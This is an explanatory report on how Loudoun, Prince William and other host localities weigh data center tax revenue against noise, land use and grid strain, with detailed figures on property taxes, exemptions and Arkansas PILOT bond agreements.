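# Data centers and local communities: how host counties weigh tax revenue against noise, land use and grid strain

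## What a data center is, and who decides whether it is built

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the cooling and electrical equipment that keeps them running. Websites, card payments, streamed films and artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on data centers. The local governments that host them can collect large sums in tax, while residents live with constant noise, industrial buildings close to homes, new power lines and, at a few sites, gas turbines.

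Loudoun County, Virginia, in the outer suburbs of Washington, has more experience of this trade than anywhere else. It had more than 250 data centers in July 2026, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes on data center development* (2026). On 17 November the county's elected Board of Supervisors voted to suspend approvals of new data centers and of the substations that supply them with power. The suspension lasts 12 months according to Cornfield (2026), *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, but 10 months according to Yurrita (2026), *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*.

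### The building and its parts

The fullest description of Virginia's data center industry is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's research body. It draws on over 250 interviews with companies, officials, utilities and residents. A typical building in the study covers 250,000 square feet, a little over four American football fields. Rows of servers inside draw electricity day and night and turn it into heat, which cooling equipment (fans, chillers or water towers, on the roof or beside the walls) must remove continuously. Many sites connect to the high-voltage grid through a substation, a yard of transformers that steps the power down to a level the building can use. If the grid fails, backup diesel generators, each about the size of a truck trailer, take over. The median Virginia site has 35.

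According to JLARC, a small data center needs 5 to 20 megawatts (MW, a million watts) of power and a large one needs 100 MW or more. A Virginia town of 10,000 people needs about 10 MW. Developers are planning campuses that would need well over 1,000 MW, more than the state's largest nuclear reactor can produce. AI raises power demand because its servers often have graphics processors, which use a lot of power, alongside the ordinary ones.

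Very few people work in a data center once it is running. Company representatives told JLARC that a 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them the company's own technicians and engineers and the rest contractors such as electricians and security guards. That is one worker for every 5,000 square feet, compared with one for every 650 at some distribution centers. Construction employs about 1,500 people on site at its peak, but a single building takes only 12 to 18 months to put up. The figures of 50 and 1,500 are round numbers from the industry rather than counts. JLARC's work is still the reference in Virginia, and GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a George Mason University policy brief, takes its statewide jobs total from it. Local officials told JLARC that they like the small workforce because fewer workers mean less traffic and fewer children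 in the schools, so the county collects the tax money at little direct cost.

A data center's local effects come from different parts of the site, which different bodies regulate. The hum that neighbors complain about comes mostly from the cooling equipment. It is seldom loud enough to break a noise ordinance, but it is constant, and residents described migraines and broken sleep to JLARC. The exhaust comes from the diesel backup generators, which run mostly for maintenance tests. On-site gas turbines or engines, by contrast, can be the main power supply. Loudoun has one such site, Vantage's VA2, according to *Data Centers in Loudoun*, a primer from the Piedmont Environmental Council, which campaigns for tighter limits.

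A data center's demand for electricity requires a substation and overhead lines, which may cross land far from the site. Neighbors also see the large building itself, with its fences and floodlights. One resident, in comments collected by JLARC, called it "a giant monolith in the wrong place". Construction brings truck traffic, and a large campus can take seven years to finish. Some cooling systems also use a lot of water. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers use no more water than a large office building, but the Piedmont Environmental Council reports that Loudoun County's data centers together tripled their use of drinking water in four years, to nearly 952 million gallons in 2025.

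### Who decides what

No single body approves a data center. Virginia has no statewide rules on where data centers may go, so the county or city decides where to allow them, and other bodies decide most of the other questions.

| Decision | Who makes it | The county's part |
|---|---|---|
| Where data centers and substations may stand | County board, through zoning | Decides |
| Rates of the two local property taxes | County board | Decides |
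| Sales tax exemption for data center equipment | Virginia General Assembly | Can lobby |
| What powers a county has | General Assembly and the courts | Can lobby or go to court |
| Planning the regional grid and running the wholesale power market | PJM, the grid organization for Virginia and several other eastern and midwestern states, with the utilities | No vote |
| Electricity rates | State Corporation Commission (SCC) | No vote |
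| Most high-voltage lines and their routes | SCC | Can testify or join the case |
| Air permits for generators and turbines | Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) | No vote |

Zoning is the county's strongest tool. A zoning ordinance divides the county into districts and lists the uses each district allows. Where a data center is a by-right use, the developer needs no public hearing or vote of the elected board. County staff check the site plan against the ordinance and must approve it if it complies, as Loudoun County explained to worried residents in a notice online by April 2024. Staff also cannot negotiate for more than the ordinance requires, such as a wider setback from neighbors.

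A special exception (other Virginia localities call it a special permit) takes longer and lets the board refuse a project or attach conditions, such as a lower building. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, a law firm's alert to clients, lists the steps as staff review, a Planning Commission hearing, and then a hearing and vote by the Board of Supervisors. Where a district bars data centers altogether, the developer can still ask the board to rezone the land, which also requires a hearing and a vote.

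Loudoun ended by-right approval for data centers in March 2025. Under state law, a landowner who already had an approval may have a vested right to build that later changes to the ordinance cannot take away, so construction in the county today reflects votes from years ago.

The board also sets the rates of the two local taxes that matter most for data centers. The real property tax is a yearly tax on land and buildings. The business personal property tax is a yearly tax on movable business equipment, which in a data center means mostly servers. Servers are expensive and lose taxable value quickly, but that value resets when companies replace them, about every five years. State law lets a locality tax computer equipment at a lower rate than other equipment, and some have cut the rate sharply to attract the industry. JLARC estimates that the same $150 million of equipment would bring one locality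 $10.8 million over five years and another $0.4 million.

The state decides whether to grant the sales tax exemption. Data centers and their tenants pay no sales tax on servers, cooling equipment, generators and many other purchases if they meet minimum levels of investment and hiring. Part of every sales tax payment in Virginia goes to local government, and the exemption covers that part too, so the legislature's decision reduces local revenue as well as the state's.

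Virginia also follows Dillon's Rule, the doctrine that a local government has only the powers the state has granted it. The effect is a good deal of uncertainty. JLARC found localities that did not know whether they could demand a sound study before approving a data center, or write noise limits into their zoning. (A 2026 state law now requires site assessments that cover sound at homes and schools within 500 feet, according to the Compute Law Blog.)

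The same doctrine puts the legality of Loudoun's pause in doubt. In a 2024 notice, the county told residents that the board had no legal authority to impose a moratorium because it must consider each application on its merits. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), another law firm's alert, reports that County Attorney Leo Rogers gave the board similar advice in July 2026. Rogers said that moratoria are unlawful in Virginia except in narrow circumstances such as a water crisis, and that a pause probably could not cover projects that staff approve without the board. The supervisors went ahead in November anyway. If Rogers is right, the pause is open to legal challenge unless it fits one of the exceptions. Maryland gives its counties broader powers, known as home rule, and Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium there in July.

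The county has very little say over electricity. The utility, which is Dominion Energy in much of Virginia and a customer-owned cooperative in other parts, works with PJM to determine which new lines a large customer will need. PJM and the utilities plan the lines centrally, but nobody plans the region's power plants that way. The SCC sets rates and approves most high-voltage lines, and its approval of a line counts as compliance with local plans and zoning. Substations do need local zoning approval, so Loudoun's board could include them in its pause but not the lines that run to them.

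DEQ issues air permits that limit when and for how long a site's generators may run, and how much the site may emit in a year. In 2026 the legislature barred the department from issuing permits to data centers whose generators emit more than a set amount, according to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became 'Data Center Alley'*.

### Why the industry gathered in Loudoun

The Pentagon, the CIA and their contractors needed data processing in Northern Virginia long before the public internet. MAE-East, an early exchange point for traffic between networks, opened in 1993 and moved into Loudoun in 1998. The internet companies AOL and UUNET set up headquarters in the county and brought a great deal of fiber-optic cable. In 2000 a county zoning administrator ruled that data centers counted as office parks, which opened the way to 25 years of by-right building. The dot-com crash then left empty buildings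 and unused fiber. Homes made up 81 percent of the county's tax base when the housing crash of 2008 cut that base by about a third. Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, flew to Seattle to pitch Loudoun to Microsoft and Amazon; the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County’s commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia into a data center hub* has Rizer's own account. Land was available and power was cheap. The legislature passed a first sales tax exemption in 2008, which applied to very few localities, and a statewide one in 2010. After that the cluster attracted more data centers, because those that exchange traffic do it faster when they are close together.

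It is hard to say how much each of these causes mattered. Companies told JLARC that the exemption weighed heavily in their choice of location, but they benefit from it, and JLARC believes its importance cannot be measured precisely. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, reviews the research on how developers choose sites and ranks available power first, with fiber close behind. That is a problem for Loudoun, where both power and land are getting scarce. AI models can also be trained far from their users, so counties with no history in the industry can now compete for training facilities.

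Loudoun's lead in data centers is still very large. Counts differ, partly because some tally buildings and others sites or permits. States Newsroom reports more than 250, while *Beyond Loudoun* (Janney, 2026) lists 200 in operation and 117 in the pipeline at the end of 2025. Neighboring Prince William County had 44 by Janney's count. According to the Piedmont Environmental Council, total electricity demand in Loudoun rose from 1,000 MW in 2018 to 5,330 MW in 2025, nearly a quarter of Dominion's load in Virginia.

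### Who gains and who pays

The host county collects the tax revenue from a data center. Data centers supply almost half of Loudoun's property tax revenue, NOTUS reports, and the county has used the money to lower homeowners' tax rate. The noise affects only a few streets. JLARC found that 29 percent of Virginia's operating data center properties lay within 200 feet of land zoned for homes, and that noise had been a problem for neighbors of at least 15 sites, a tenth of the total. Power costs are spread across a whole region. In 2024 JLARC concluded that data centers were paying all the utility costs they caused, but it expected their growth to raise other customers' bills.

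A family living across the road from a Loudoun data center hears its hum but gets the same lower tax rate as a family two miles away that hears nothing. A Dominion customer in Norfolk gets none of the tax revenue, may still pay for part of the new grid, and has no vote for the Loudoun supervisors who decide zoning.

The evidence on this bargain is scattered. County budgets and tax agreements show the money involved, and economists have estimated how data centers affect jobs and house prices. Sound measurements cover noise, and air permits and emissions studies cover exhaust. Rate cases and grid studies deal with who pays for power, and power-line cases deal with how much say a locality has over the routes. Other evidence comes from zoning votes and lawsuits and, more recently, from polls and ballots in which residents have given their views.

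## What county budgets show about tax revenue

Loudoun County expects data centers to pay nearly $1.3 billion in local property taxes in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 July 2026. About $417 million of that is real property tax on land and buildings, and $879 million is business personal property tax on the equipment inside. These figures come from a chart of the proposed budget in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The board later adopted a budget with both tax rates unchanged, at $0.805 per $100 of assessed value for real property and $4.15 for data center equipment, according to *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate* in the Blue Ridge Leader, a local newspaper. The final totals should therefore be close to the proposed ones.

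Data centers supply 45 percent of Loudoun County's tax revenue, according to City Journal. The Loudoun Coalition, a civic group that wants the county to depend less on the industry, gets the same share from the adopted budget in its *FY 2027 Budget*. It calculates that data centers also supply 69 percent of the year's increase in taxes.

### Why the published shares differ

The same $1.3 billion is 24 percent of Loudoun's $5.4 billion budget, which includes the schools, and 45 percent of its tax revenue. It is also more than the county spends on everything outside the school system.

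Published figures for data centers' share of Loudoun County's revenue use different revenue totals and different years. In December 2024, JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, reported that data centers provided up to 31 percent of all local revenue in five Virginia localities with mature data center markets. The 31 percent is almost certainly Loudoun's figure, and it reflects older budgets. In February 2025, County Administrator Tim Hemstreet said the industry provided 38 percent of revenue in the general fund, the county's main account, in a speech published in Blue Ridge Leader as *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center alley has lessons to teach* (2025) puts the share at "nearly half" of property taxes alone and adds that data centers occupy about 4 percent of the county's commercial parcels.

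The highest figure in circulation comes from NetChoice's *Data Centers Help Local Communities* (2026). NetChoice, a technology industry group, puts data center taxes at about $895 million and calls that over 95 percent of the county's "entire operating budget". The budget figure it used must exclude the schools, whose operating budget alone is $2.1 billion.

Even allowing for all this, data centers' share of local tax funding has grown. The Loudoun Coalition's *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023) gives a share of about 33 percent for fiscal 2024. The same group's figure three years later is 45 percent, apparently calculated with the same denominator.

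### What one building pays

*Do Data Centers Increase Your Taxes?*, published by the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, an advocacy group, puts the assessed value of Loudoun's data centers at $600 a square foot. A typical 250,000-square-foot building would therefore be assessed at $150 million, and its owner would owe about $1.2 million a year in real property tax at the rate of $0.805 per $100.

That is probably too low by now. Revenue of $417 million at a tax rate of $0.805 per $100 implies about $52 billion of property, and City Journal reports almost 50 million square feet of data centers in the county. That averages a little over $1,000 a square foot, or $2.1 million a year in tax for the same building, although some of the value is presumably undeveloped land.

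In Loudoun, the tax rate on cooling plant and generators also depends on who installed them. According to *Taxation of Data Centers*, by two county tax officials (Williams and Rivard, 2023), chillers, generators and backup batteries count as part of the building when the owner fits it out, and are taxed at the $0.805 rate. When a tenant rents a bare shell and installs the same machines, they count as business personal property and are taxed at $4.15. Neighboring Prince William County draws a similar line, which has a large effect on building values there. Its fully equipped data centers average about $1,580 a square foot and its shells about $390.

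The county taxes equipment each year on a percentage of what the company paid for it, and that percentage falls each year. *Virginia Loudoun County property tax updates*, by the tax consultancy DMA, lists the percentages in force since January 2026. For $100 million of servers with no replacements, they work out as follows.

| Year after purchase | Share of cost taxed | Taxable value | Tax at $4.15 per $100 |
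|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $60 million | $2.49 million |
| 2 | 45% | $45 million | $1.87 million |
| 3 | 30% | $30 million | $1.25 million |
| 4 | 15% | $15 million | $0.62 million |
| 5 | 10% | $10 million | $0.42 million |
| 6 and later | 5% | $5 million | $0.21 million |

The tax on a building worth $100 million is $805,000 every year. The tax on the servers is three times as much in their first year and less than the building's from the fourth year on. Equipment still brings in more tax overall because companies buy so much of it and keep buying more. According to Prince William County's *Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2025), operators there reported equipment that cost $21.1 billion, or $1,746 per square foot of data center. After depreciation, $487 per square foot was taxable. With that much equipment per square foot, a 250,000-square-foot data center in Loudoun would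 generate about $5.1 million a year in equipment tax, at least twice the tax on the building.

If the company replaces all the servers after five years at the same price, its tax bill in year six goes back to $2.49 million. If it replaces a fifth of them every year, the county collects a steady $1.33 million a year. A six-year cycle would lower that to $1.14 million, and a four-year cycle would raise it to $1.56 million.

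These differences matter because operators now keep servers for five to six years or longer, up from three to four, according to Prince William County. County staff welcome the change because it makes revenue steadier. By the arithmetic above, it also reduces revenue, by about a quarter when a four-year cycle becomes a six-year one, unless the new equipment costs more than the old. AI equipment often does cost more, and companies also tend to replace its graphics processors sooner than the rest.

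Data centers in Prince William County added about $100 million of furniture and fixtures (a category separate from computers) in the year to 2025, but the taxable value of the whole category rose only from $628.3 million to $629.4 million. Depreciation on older items offset nearly all of the new spending.

Counties set these percentages, within limits. State law requires Loudoun to tax equipment at fair market value. Its Commissioner of the Revenue, Robert Wertz, changed the schedule after a consultant compared it with market values and other localities' schedules, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. The old schedule started at 50 percent and fell by ten points a year. The new one takes 20 percent more tax in the first year and 25 percent less in the fourth, so the county's income now depends even more on recent purchases.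 Henrico County, near Richmond, taxes computers at 75 percent of cost in the first year and 55 percent in the second, according to the schedule its Economic Development Authority publishes.

This revenue depends on companies declaring what they own, and nobody outside the tax office can check how complete the declarations are. Williams and Rivard describe operators who cite nondisclosure agreements when the county asks for a list of their tenants, and tenants who never file a return. Loudoun had to summon one large operator to get records. Another operator listed "rebates" on its equipment as assets of negative value, and the state took ten months to advise the county that rebates can reduce the taxable cost if they meet certain criteria.

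### Where Loudoun's money went

The most visible use of the revenue is a lower tax rate for homeowners. Loudoun County's board has cut the real property rate every year for a decade, from $1.145 per $100 in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, a 30 percent reduction. Arlington County, which is closer to Washington, raised its rate to $1.053 in April 2026, according to its *FY 2027 Adopted Budget* (2026). The average Loudoun homeowner paid about $6,280 in 2025. At Arlington's new rate, the tax on the same house would be about $8,200.

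Lower tax rates have not always meant lower bills, because house values rose. The average bill fell by $57 in 2025, and the county expected it to rise by $141 in 2026 with the rate unchanged.

Cutting the real estate tax rate is also a poorly targeted way to help residents, because townhouses and data centers pay the same rate. Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County real estate assessments available online* (2026) gives the county's taxable real estate as $185.6 billion, of which $68 billion is commercial, and the Loudoun Coalition puts data centers at 71 percent of business property. These figures imply that data centers hold about a quarter of the county's taxable real estate and would therefore receive about a quarter of the money from any rate cut. A supervisor in Louisa County, a newer host, gave this as the reason for preferring rebates for residents over a lower real estate rate, according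 to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*.

Virginia counties can set a separate tax rate for vehicles. Loudoun has cut its vehicle rate to $3.09 per $100 of value for 2026 and plans to cut it to $2.94 for 2027, but has kept data center equipment at $4.15, the rate that used to apply to both. Before any state relief, the owner of a $30,000 car owes $927 for 2026, compared with $1,245 at the old rate.

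Schools received the largest share of the new money in fiscal 2027, an increase of $105 million. The county also added 188 positions, raised pay and put $29 million into its housing fund.

According to a comparison by the Loudoun Coalition, Loudoun's six-year construction plan grew from $3.78 billion in the fiscal 2025 version to $4.25 billion in the fiscal 2027 version. Cash from local taxes rose by $347 million, while borrowing rose by only $64 million. Paying cash saves interest and leaves no debt to repay if data center revenue drops. But the cash adds to borrowing more than it replaces it, since borrowing still covers over half of the plan.

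City Journal calls data center money a windfall, which describes Loudoun's surpluses better than the rest of the revenue. The county ended fiscal 2024 with a surplus of $259 million and fiscal 2025 with one of $194 million, the latter largely because the equipment tax had again beaten the forecast, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *BOS assigns $194M FY25 budget surplus to one-time priorities*. County policy reserves surpluses for one-time purposes. The other $1.3 billion is planned, recurring income that pays for teachers and deputies, whose salaries fall due every year. Had the county treated that money as a windfall, it would have saved much more of it. By the Loudoun Coalition's count, county departments' spending grew by about 8 percent a year from fiscal 2018 to 2022 and by 10 percent a year from 2023 to 2027, while the population grew by 1.5 percent in 2022.

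### What data centers cost the county

Loudoun County estimates that it spends about 4 cents of each tax dollar from data centers on services for them, compared with about 25 cents for typical commercial property, according to City Journal. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity reports $26 in taxes for every dollar of services, which is clearly the same estimate inverted.

Estimates of fiscal impact depend on how the analyst assigns costs. Prince William County's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) includes appendices on alternative methods. A per capita multiplier assigns each new worker or resident the average cost of public services, while a marginal cost approach counts only the extra spending a development causes. Data centers appear to cost the county little under either method because they employ few people.

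Loudoun would keep most of its $1.3 billion in data center tax revenue under either estimate of service costs. If services cost 4 cents per dollar of revenue, the county would spend about $52 million on them. At 25 cents, the figure for ordinary commercial property, it would still keep about $970 million.

Estimates of what homeowners save are weaker. NetChoice calculates that without data centers, the typical Loudoun homeowner's tax bill would have to rise by about $5,800 a year, or 91 percent, to maintain current services. Dividing the $895 million in data center tax revenue by $5,800 gives about 154,000, or roughly one home for every three of the county's 440,000 residents, so NetChoice seems to have spread the entire revenue across the county's houses. This assumes that Loudoun would have hired the same staff and built the same parks without the money, and that nothing else taxable would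 stand on the land. The true saving is probably much lower, though still large.

These figures include only the county's own spending. County accounts don't show when a family near a data center buys thicker windows or sells its home and moves. Loudoun's budget also leaves out higher power bills in other counties.

### Prince William and the smaller hosts

Prince William's data center revenue came later than Loudoun's and has grown faster. Data centers paid the county $166.4 million in tax year 2023, $293.7 million in 2024 (up 77 percent) and $465.9 million in 2025 (up 59 percent). By then the county had 55 completed data center buildings and 17 more under construction.

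Part of that growth came from rate increases. The county taxed computer equipment at only $1.25 per $100 of assessed value until 2019, and supervisors then raised the rate in steps.

| Tax year | Rate per $100 on computer equipment | Computer equipment tax from data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.25 | $20.3 million |
| 2022 | $1.65 | $40.4 million |
| 2023 | $2.15 | $66.4 million |
| 2024 | $3.70 | $123.9 million |
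| 2025 | $4.15 | $218.1 million |
| 2026 | $4.50 | not yet reported |

Prince William County's *Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2024) attributes $51.9 million of the 2024 revenue to the rate increase, about nine-tenths of the year's gain from computer equipment. In 2025 the rate accounted for about $24 million of the $94 million gain, and the rest came from more equipment.

Construction did not slow as the rate more than tripled, and ten buildings opened in the latest year. But developers had committed to those buildings years earlier, so they are poor evidence of how companies will respond to the $4.50 rate, which is now higher than Loudoun's.

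Prince William's supervisors have used data center tax revenue much as Loudoun's did. For fiscal 2026 they raised the equipment rate and cut the vehicle rate from $3.70 to $3.50, at a cost of $13.2 million (WTOP, *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers*, 2025). The next year, Potomac Local reports, Supervisor George Stewart opposed a $181 increase in the average residential tax bill while data center revenue was surging. The board eventually cut the real estate rate from $0.906 to $0.865, which lowered the average bill by $56 from the previous year, according to the Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, a supervisor's message to constituents.

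Most hosts collect far less than Loudoun. In the lowest of the five localities in JLARC's range, data centers brought in under 1 percent of local revenue. Leesburg, a town inside Loudoun with its own budget, put $2.96 million of data center equipment tax into a general fund of $95.2 million, or about 3 percent, according to *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. The town collects small taxes on property within its limits, while the county taxes the large campuses across the rest of eastern Loudoun. To get Loudoun's results, a new host needs as many buildings as Loudoun and a high tax rate on equipment, and some counties have given up much of that rate to attract the first building.

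### Forecast misses and the reserve

Officials find the equipment tax hard to forecast because it depends on when companies buy equipment, and companies do not tell the county their plans. Loudoun County budgeted more than $576 million from the tax for fiscal 2023, WUSA9 reports, and almost $561 million for fiscal 2024, according to Greene's *Planning puzzle*, a local newspaper article.

Loudoun County was cautious because it had recently overestimated a year's revenue, when operators upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mostly because of grid problems. The next year's estimate was more conservative and proved too low, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. An early shortfall was less than 3 percent of general fund revenue, according to *Loudoun's Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs*, a post on the Virginia policy blog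 Bacon's Rebellion. Caleb Weitz, an assistant finance director for the county, said at the time that it was too early to separate the effects of the pandemic from changes in the industry.

Recent forecasting errors have been underestimates, as Loudoun's surpluses show. Prince William County's *Revenues* (2026) lists a fiscal 2026 budget of $218 million in tax revenue from all business equipment, including data centers'. The tax year that funds that budget brought in about $277 million. The county now expects $334.7 million for fiscal 2027 and growth of only 2 to 4 percent a year after that.

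Long-range forecasts have an even wider margin of error. An article from about 2020 on NetChoice's website reports a projection that revenue from Loudoun's computer equipment tax could reach $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion by 2030. That revenue would have to rise 70 percent from its fiscal 2027 level to reach the bottom of the range. County staff were already warning of "over-reliance" on a single revenue source, and their suggested remedies included lowering the rate or moving some of the money to one-time needs.

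The rest of Loudoun's commercial base has not grown as fast as its data centers. According to Williams and Rivard, the value of data center real estate rose from $7.6 billion in 2021 to $18.4 billion in 2023, while offices stayed at $2.4 billion. By 2025 data centers were worth $41 billion. The county is running short of land and power for new ones, and its board has paused approvals. Existing buildings will continue to bring in tax revenue, but revenue from the equipment inside them will shrink unless tenants keep buying more. Virginia has also started to tax the industry at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, while keeping its sales tax exemption. The new tax falls largely on sites in Loudoun and Prince William, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*.

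Loudoun's board created the Revenue Stabilization Fund in 2023 to address the risk. The fund's target is 10 percent of a year's property taxes from data centers. It held $80 million through fiscal 2025, and Hemstreet proposed adding $47.7 million in fiscal 2026 to reach the target. At fiscal 2027 revenue, the target would be about $130 million.

Suppose data center operators normally replace a fifth of their servers every year and then, for one year, buy a third less than usual. Under the depreciation schedule, Loudoun County's equipment tax would fall by about 11 percent, or $100 million, and the stabilization fund could cover most or all of the loss once. If operators bought nothing for a year, the tax would fall by a third, about $300 million. No downturn of that size has happened in Loudoun, and the county also has other reserves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution put its total reserves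 at about $1.4 billion in 2025, a little more than one year of data center revenue. Although City Journal compares the county with Norway and its oil money, Loudoun spends nearly all of what comes in, and the stabilization fund is a cushion for a single bad year.

### How the school-aid formula responds

Rich counties in Virginia get less state money for schools, and data centers make a county look richer. The state sets a cost for a basic school program and uses a number called the Local Composite Index to decide how much of it each locality must pay. In simplified form:

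index = 0.45 × (0.5 × property + 0.4 × income + 0.1 × retail sales)

Each term in the index is the local figure divided by the state average, measured partly per pupil and partly per resident. A locality that is average on all three terms has an index of 0.45, so it pays 45 percent of the cost and the state pays 55 percent. The index cannot go above 0.8.

If data centers push the value of that locality's real estate to 20 percent above the state average while incomes and sales stay the same, the index rises to 0.495 and the state's share falls to 50.5 percent. The locality then loses $4.5 million a year in state aid for every $100 million of basic school cost. The state recalculates the index every two years from older data, so the loss begins some time after the data centers are built.

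Prince William's schools expect $910 million in state education aid in fiscal 2027, although not all of it depends on the index. The county's revenue reports and the Loudoun totals both give gross tax receipts, with no deduction for lost aid.

Two features of the formula soften the effect. First, its property term covers only real estate. Servers are personal property, so the larger of Loudoun's two data center taxes does not reduce the county's school aid. Second, the index compares each locality with the state average, so rising values in Loudoun and Prince William raise that average and slightly increase aid to counties without data centers.

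## What tax agreements and exemptions give away

Few host communities tax data centers on the terms Loudoun does. To win a data center, a county or town often agrees to tax it less, and the state usually gives up its own tax too. The usual tools are a state sales tax exemption, a reduced local rate on computer equipment, and a payment in lieu of taxes, a negotiated sum that the developer pays in place of the normal property tax. They differ in which government loses the money and in whether a later board can withdraw the discount.

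### The sales tax exemption

A company pays sales tax once, when it buys equipment. At Northern Virginia's combined rate of 6 percent, an ordinary business that buys $100 million of servers owes $6 million, of which $1 million is the local share. A data center that qualifies for Virginia's exemption owes no sales tax on the servers or their replacements.

Loudoun then taxes the same servers every year. Under its depreciation schedule and $4.15 rate, they bring the county $6.64 million over five years, more than six times the $1 million it gave up. The state and the regional funds gave up $5 million and collect no tax on the servers. If the company would not have come without the exemption, the state has lost nothing on this purchase, and the whole $6.64 million is a gain to the county. Either way, a Loudoun supervisor has good reason to defend the exemption, while a legislator whose district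 has no data centers has much less.

JLARC estimated that the exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal 2023, which implies about $15 billion of purchases at a 6 percent tax rate. By fiscal 2025 the cost had risen more than 70 percent, to about $1.6 billion. The cost depends on how much equipment companies buy, not on an amount set by the legislature, and about 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption.

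Virginia's tax exemption for data centers expires in 2035, and in 2026 a fight among lawmakers over whether to end it early helped hold up the state budget for months. The state's standing among companies was a central issue, according to Khalil (2026), in *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse*. In June, negotiators agreed to keep the exemption and add a capped tax on the electricity that data centers use, according to Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The General Assembly gave its final approval on 29 June. Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, calls the electricity tax the first statewide tax of its kind in the country.

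The new tax recovers only part of what the exemption costs. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data center drawing a steady 100 MW would owe about $9.6 million a year before any cap. To raise $1.6 billion, the state would have to tax about 16,600 MW of constant use, three times Loudoun's electricity demand in 2025. Lawmakers will probably return to the subject in 2028 (Khalil, 2026, *Negotiators reveal $207B Virginia budget compromise*).

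Other states still offer exemptions, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit theirs or attach conditions. Arkansas's category for very large data centers requires $2 billion of investment within ten years but only $3 million of pay in the first two years of operation, according to the law firm Kutak Rock. That is $1.5 million a year, or about 20 jobs at $75,000.

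### A lower rate on equipment

Virginia localities can also cut their own tax on computer equipment. Loudoun's $4.15 rate brings in $6.64 million over five years from $100 million of servers. On the same depreciation schedule, the $1.25 rate that Prince William County charged until 2019 would bring in $2 million, and a 40-cent rate would bring in $640,000.

Comparing tax rates alone can be misleading, because localities also choose what share of the purchase price to tax. A rate of $2.40 per $100 applied to 75 percent of the price and a rate of $3.60 applied to 50 percent both come to $1.80 per $100 of the price.

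A rate cut applies to every data center in the locality, including those that would have come without it. But a board can reverse the cut at the next budget, as Prince William's supervisors did when they raised their rate in steps to $4.50, so companies that plan 15 or 20 years ahead would rather have a contract.

### Payments in lieu of taxes

Arkansas offers the contract. A payment in lieu of taxes is the only property tax abatement the state allows, and it works through bonds that look alarming on a ballot. Kutak Rock's *“Act 9 Bonds” PILOT Agreements Executive Summary*, written for companies that might want one, sets out the structure:

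1. The company transfers title to the property to the city or county, which takes it off the tax rolls.
2. The city leases the property back to the company, which runs it as before.
3. The city issues industrial revenue bonds that only the lease payments back. Taxpayers do not owe the debt.
4. An affiliate of the company holds the bonds, so the rent the company pays comes back to its own corporate group as debt service.
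5. The company pays an agreed share of the normal tax each year, and the county divides the money among the school district, the county and the other bodies that would have received the tax.

The bonds don't require an outside investor and exist mainly to make the tax break lawful. Kutak Rock is right that the locality takes no financial risk on the debt, but the locality can give up as much as 65 percent of the normal tax bill for up to 30 years.

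The Arkansas statute, as published by CounselStack, makes the remaining 35 percent a legal minimum, but two state officials can approve a lower figure. The minimum applies to total payments over the first term of the lease, so a company can pay less than 35 percent in some years if it makes up the difference in others. The parties may also calculate the normal tax from the rates in force when they sign. If a school district raises its tax rate ten years later, homeowners will pay more, but the data center's minimum need not rise.

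### Clarksville

The California company Serverfarm is building a $6.6 billion data center next to the hospital in Clarksville, Arkansas, which has just under 10,000 people. According to Arkansas Advocate's *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026), the groundwork began in 2022, and a series of zoning and council approvals drew little attention. One resident, Karen Fawley, learned that work had started when she looked out of her mother's hospital window in January 2026 and saw machines clearing the hillside.

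The tax agreement came up only after that. On 13 July the city council put off a vote on the bonds, and a "community benefits package" disappeared from that evening's agenda. About a hundred people then went to a town hall that residents had organized, with more than 80 questions submitted in advance. Two of the six council members came but could not answer many of the questions. The mayor held a separate meeting at the same hour.

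Later that month the council approved two ordinances, and residents collected 425 signatures against each to force a referendum. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, gives the terms:

| Bond ceiling | What the bonds cover | Company that leases the property |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Equipment and improvements | Hatchbo LLC |
| $5 billion | Land for data center operations | SF ARK1, LLC |

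Both ordinances include a lease and a payment in lieu of taxes, so the 35 percent minimum applies unless the state officials agree to less. According to Platt's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026), voters approved the financing on 1 December 2026.

The ceiling limits how much property can receive the tax break, and it is more than eight times the announced cost of the project. The town does not have to repay the $55 billion, which a town of its size could not do. A high ceiling lets each new generation of servers come in under the same agreement. Spread over 30 years, $50 billion is about $1.7 billion of equipment a year.

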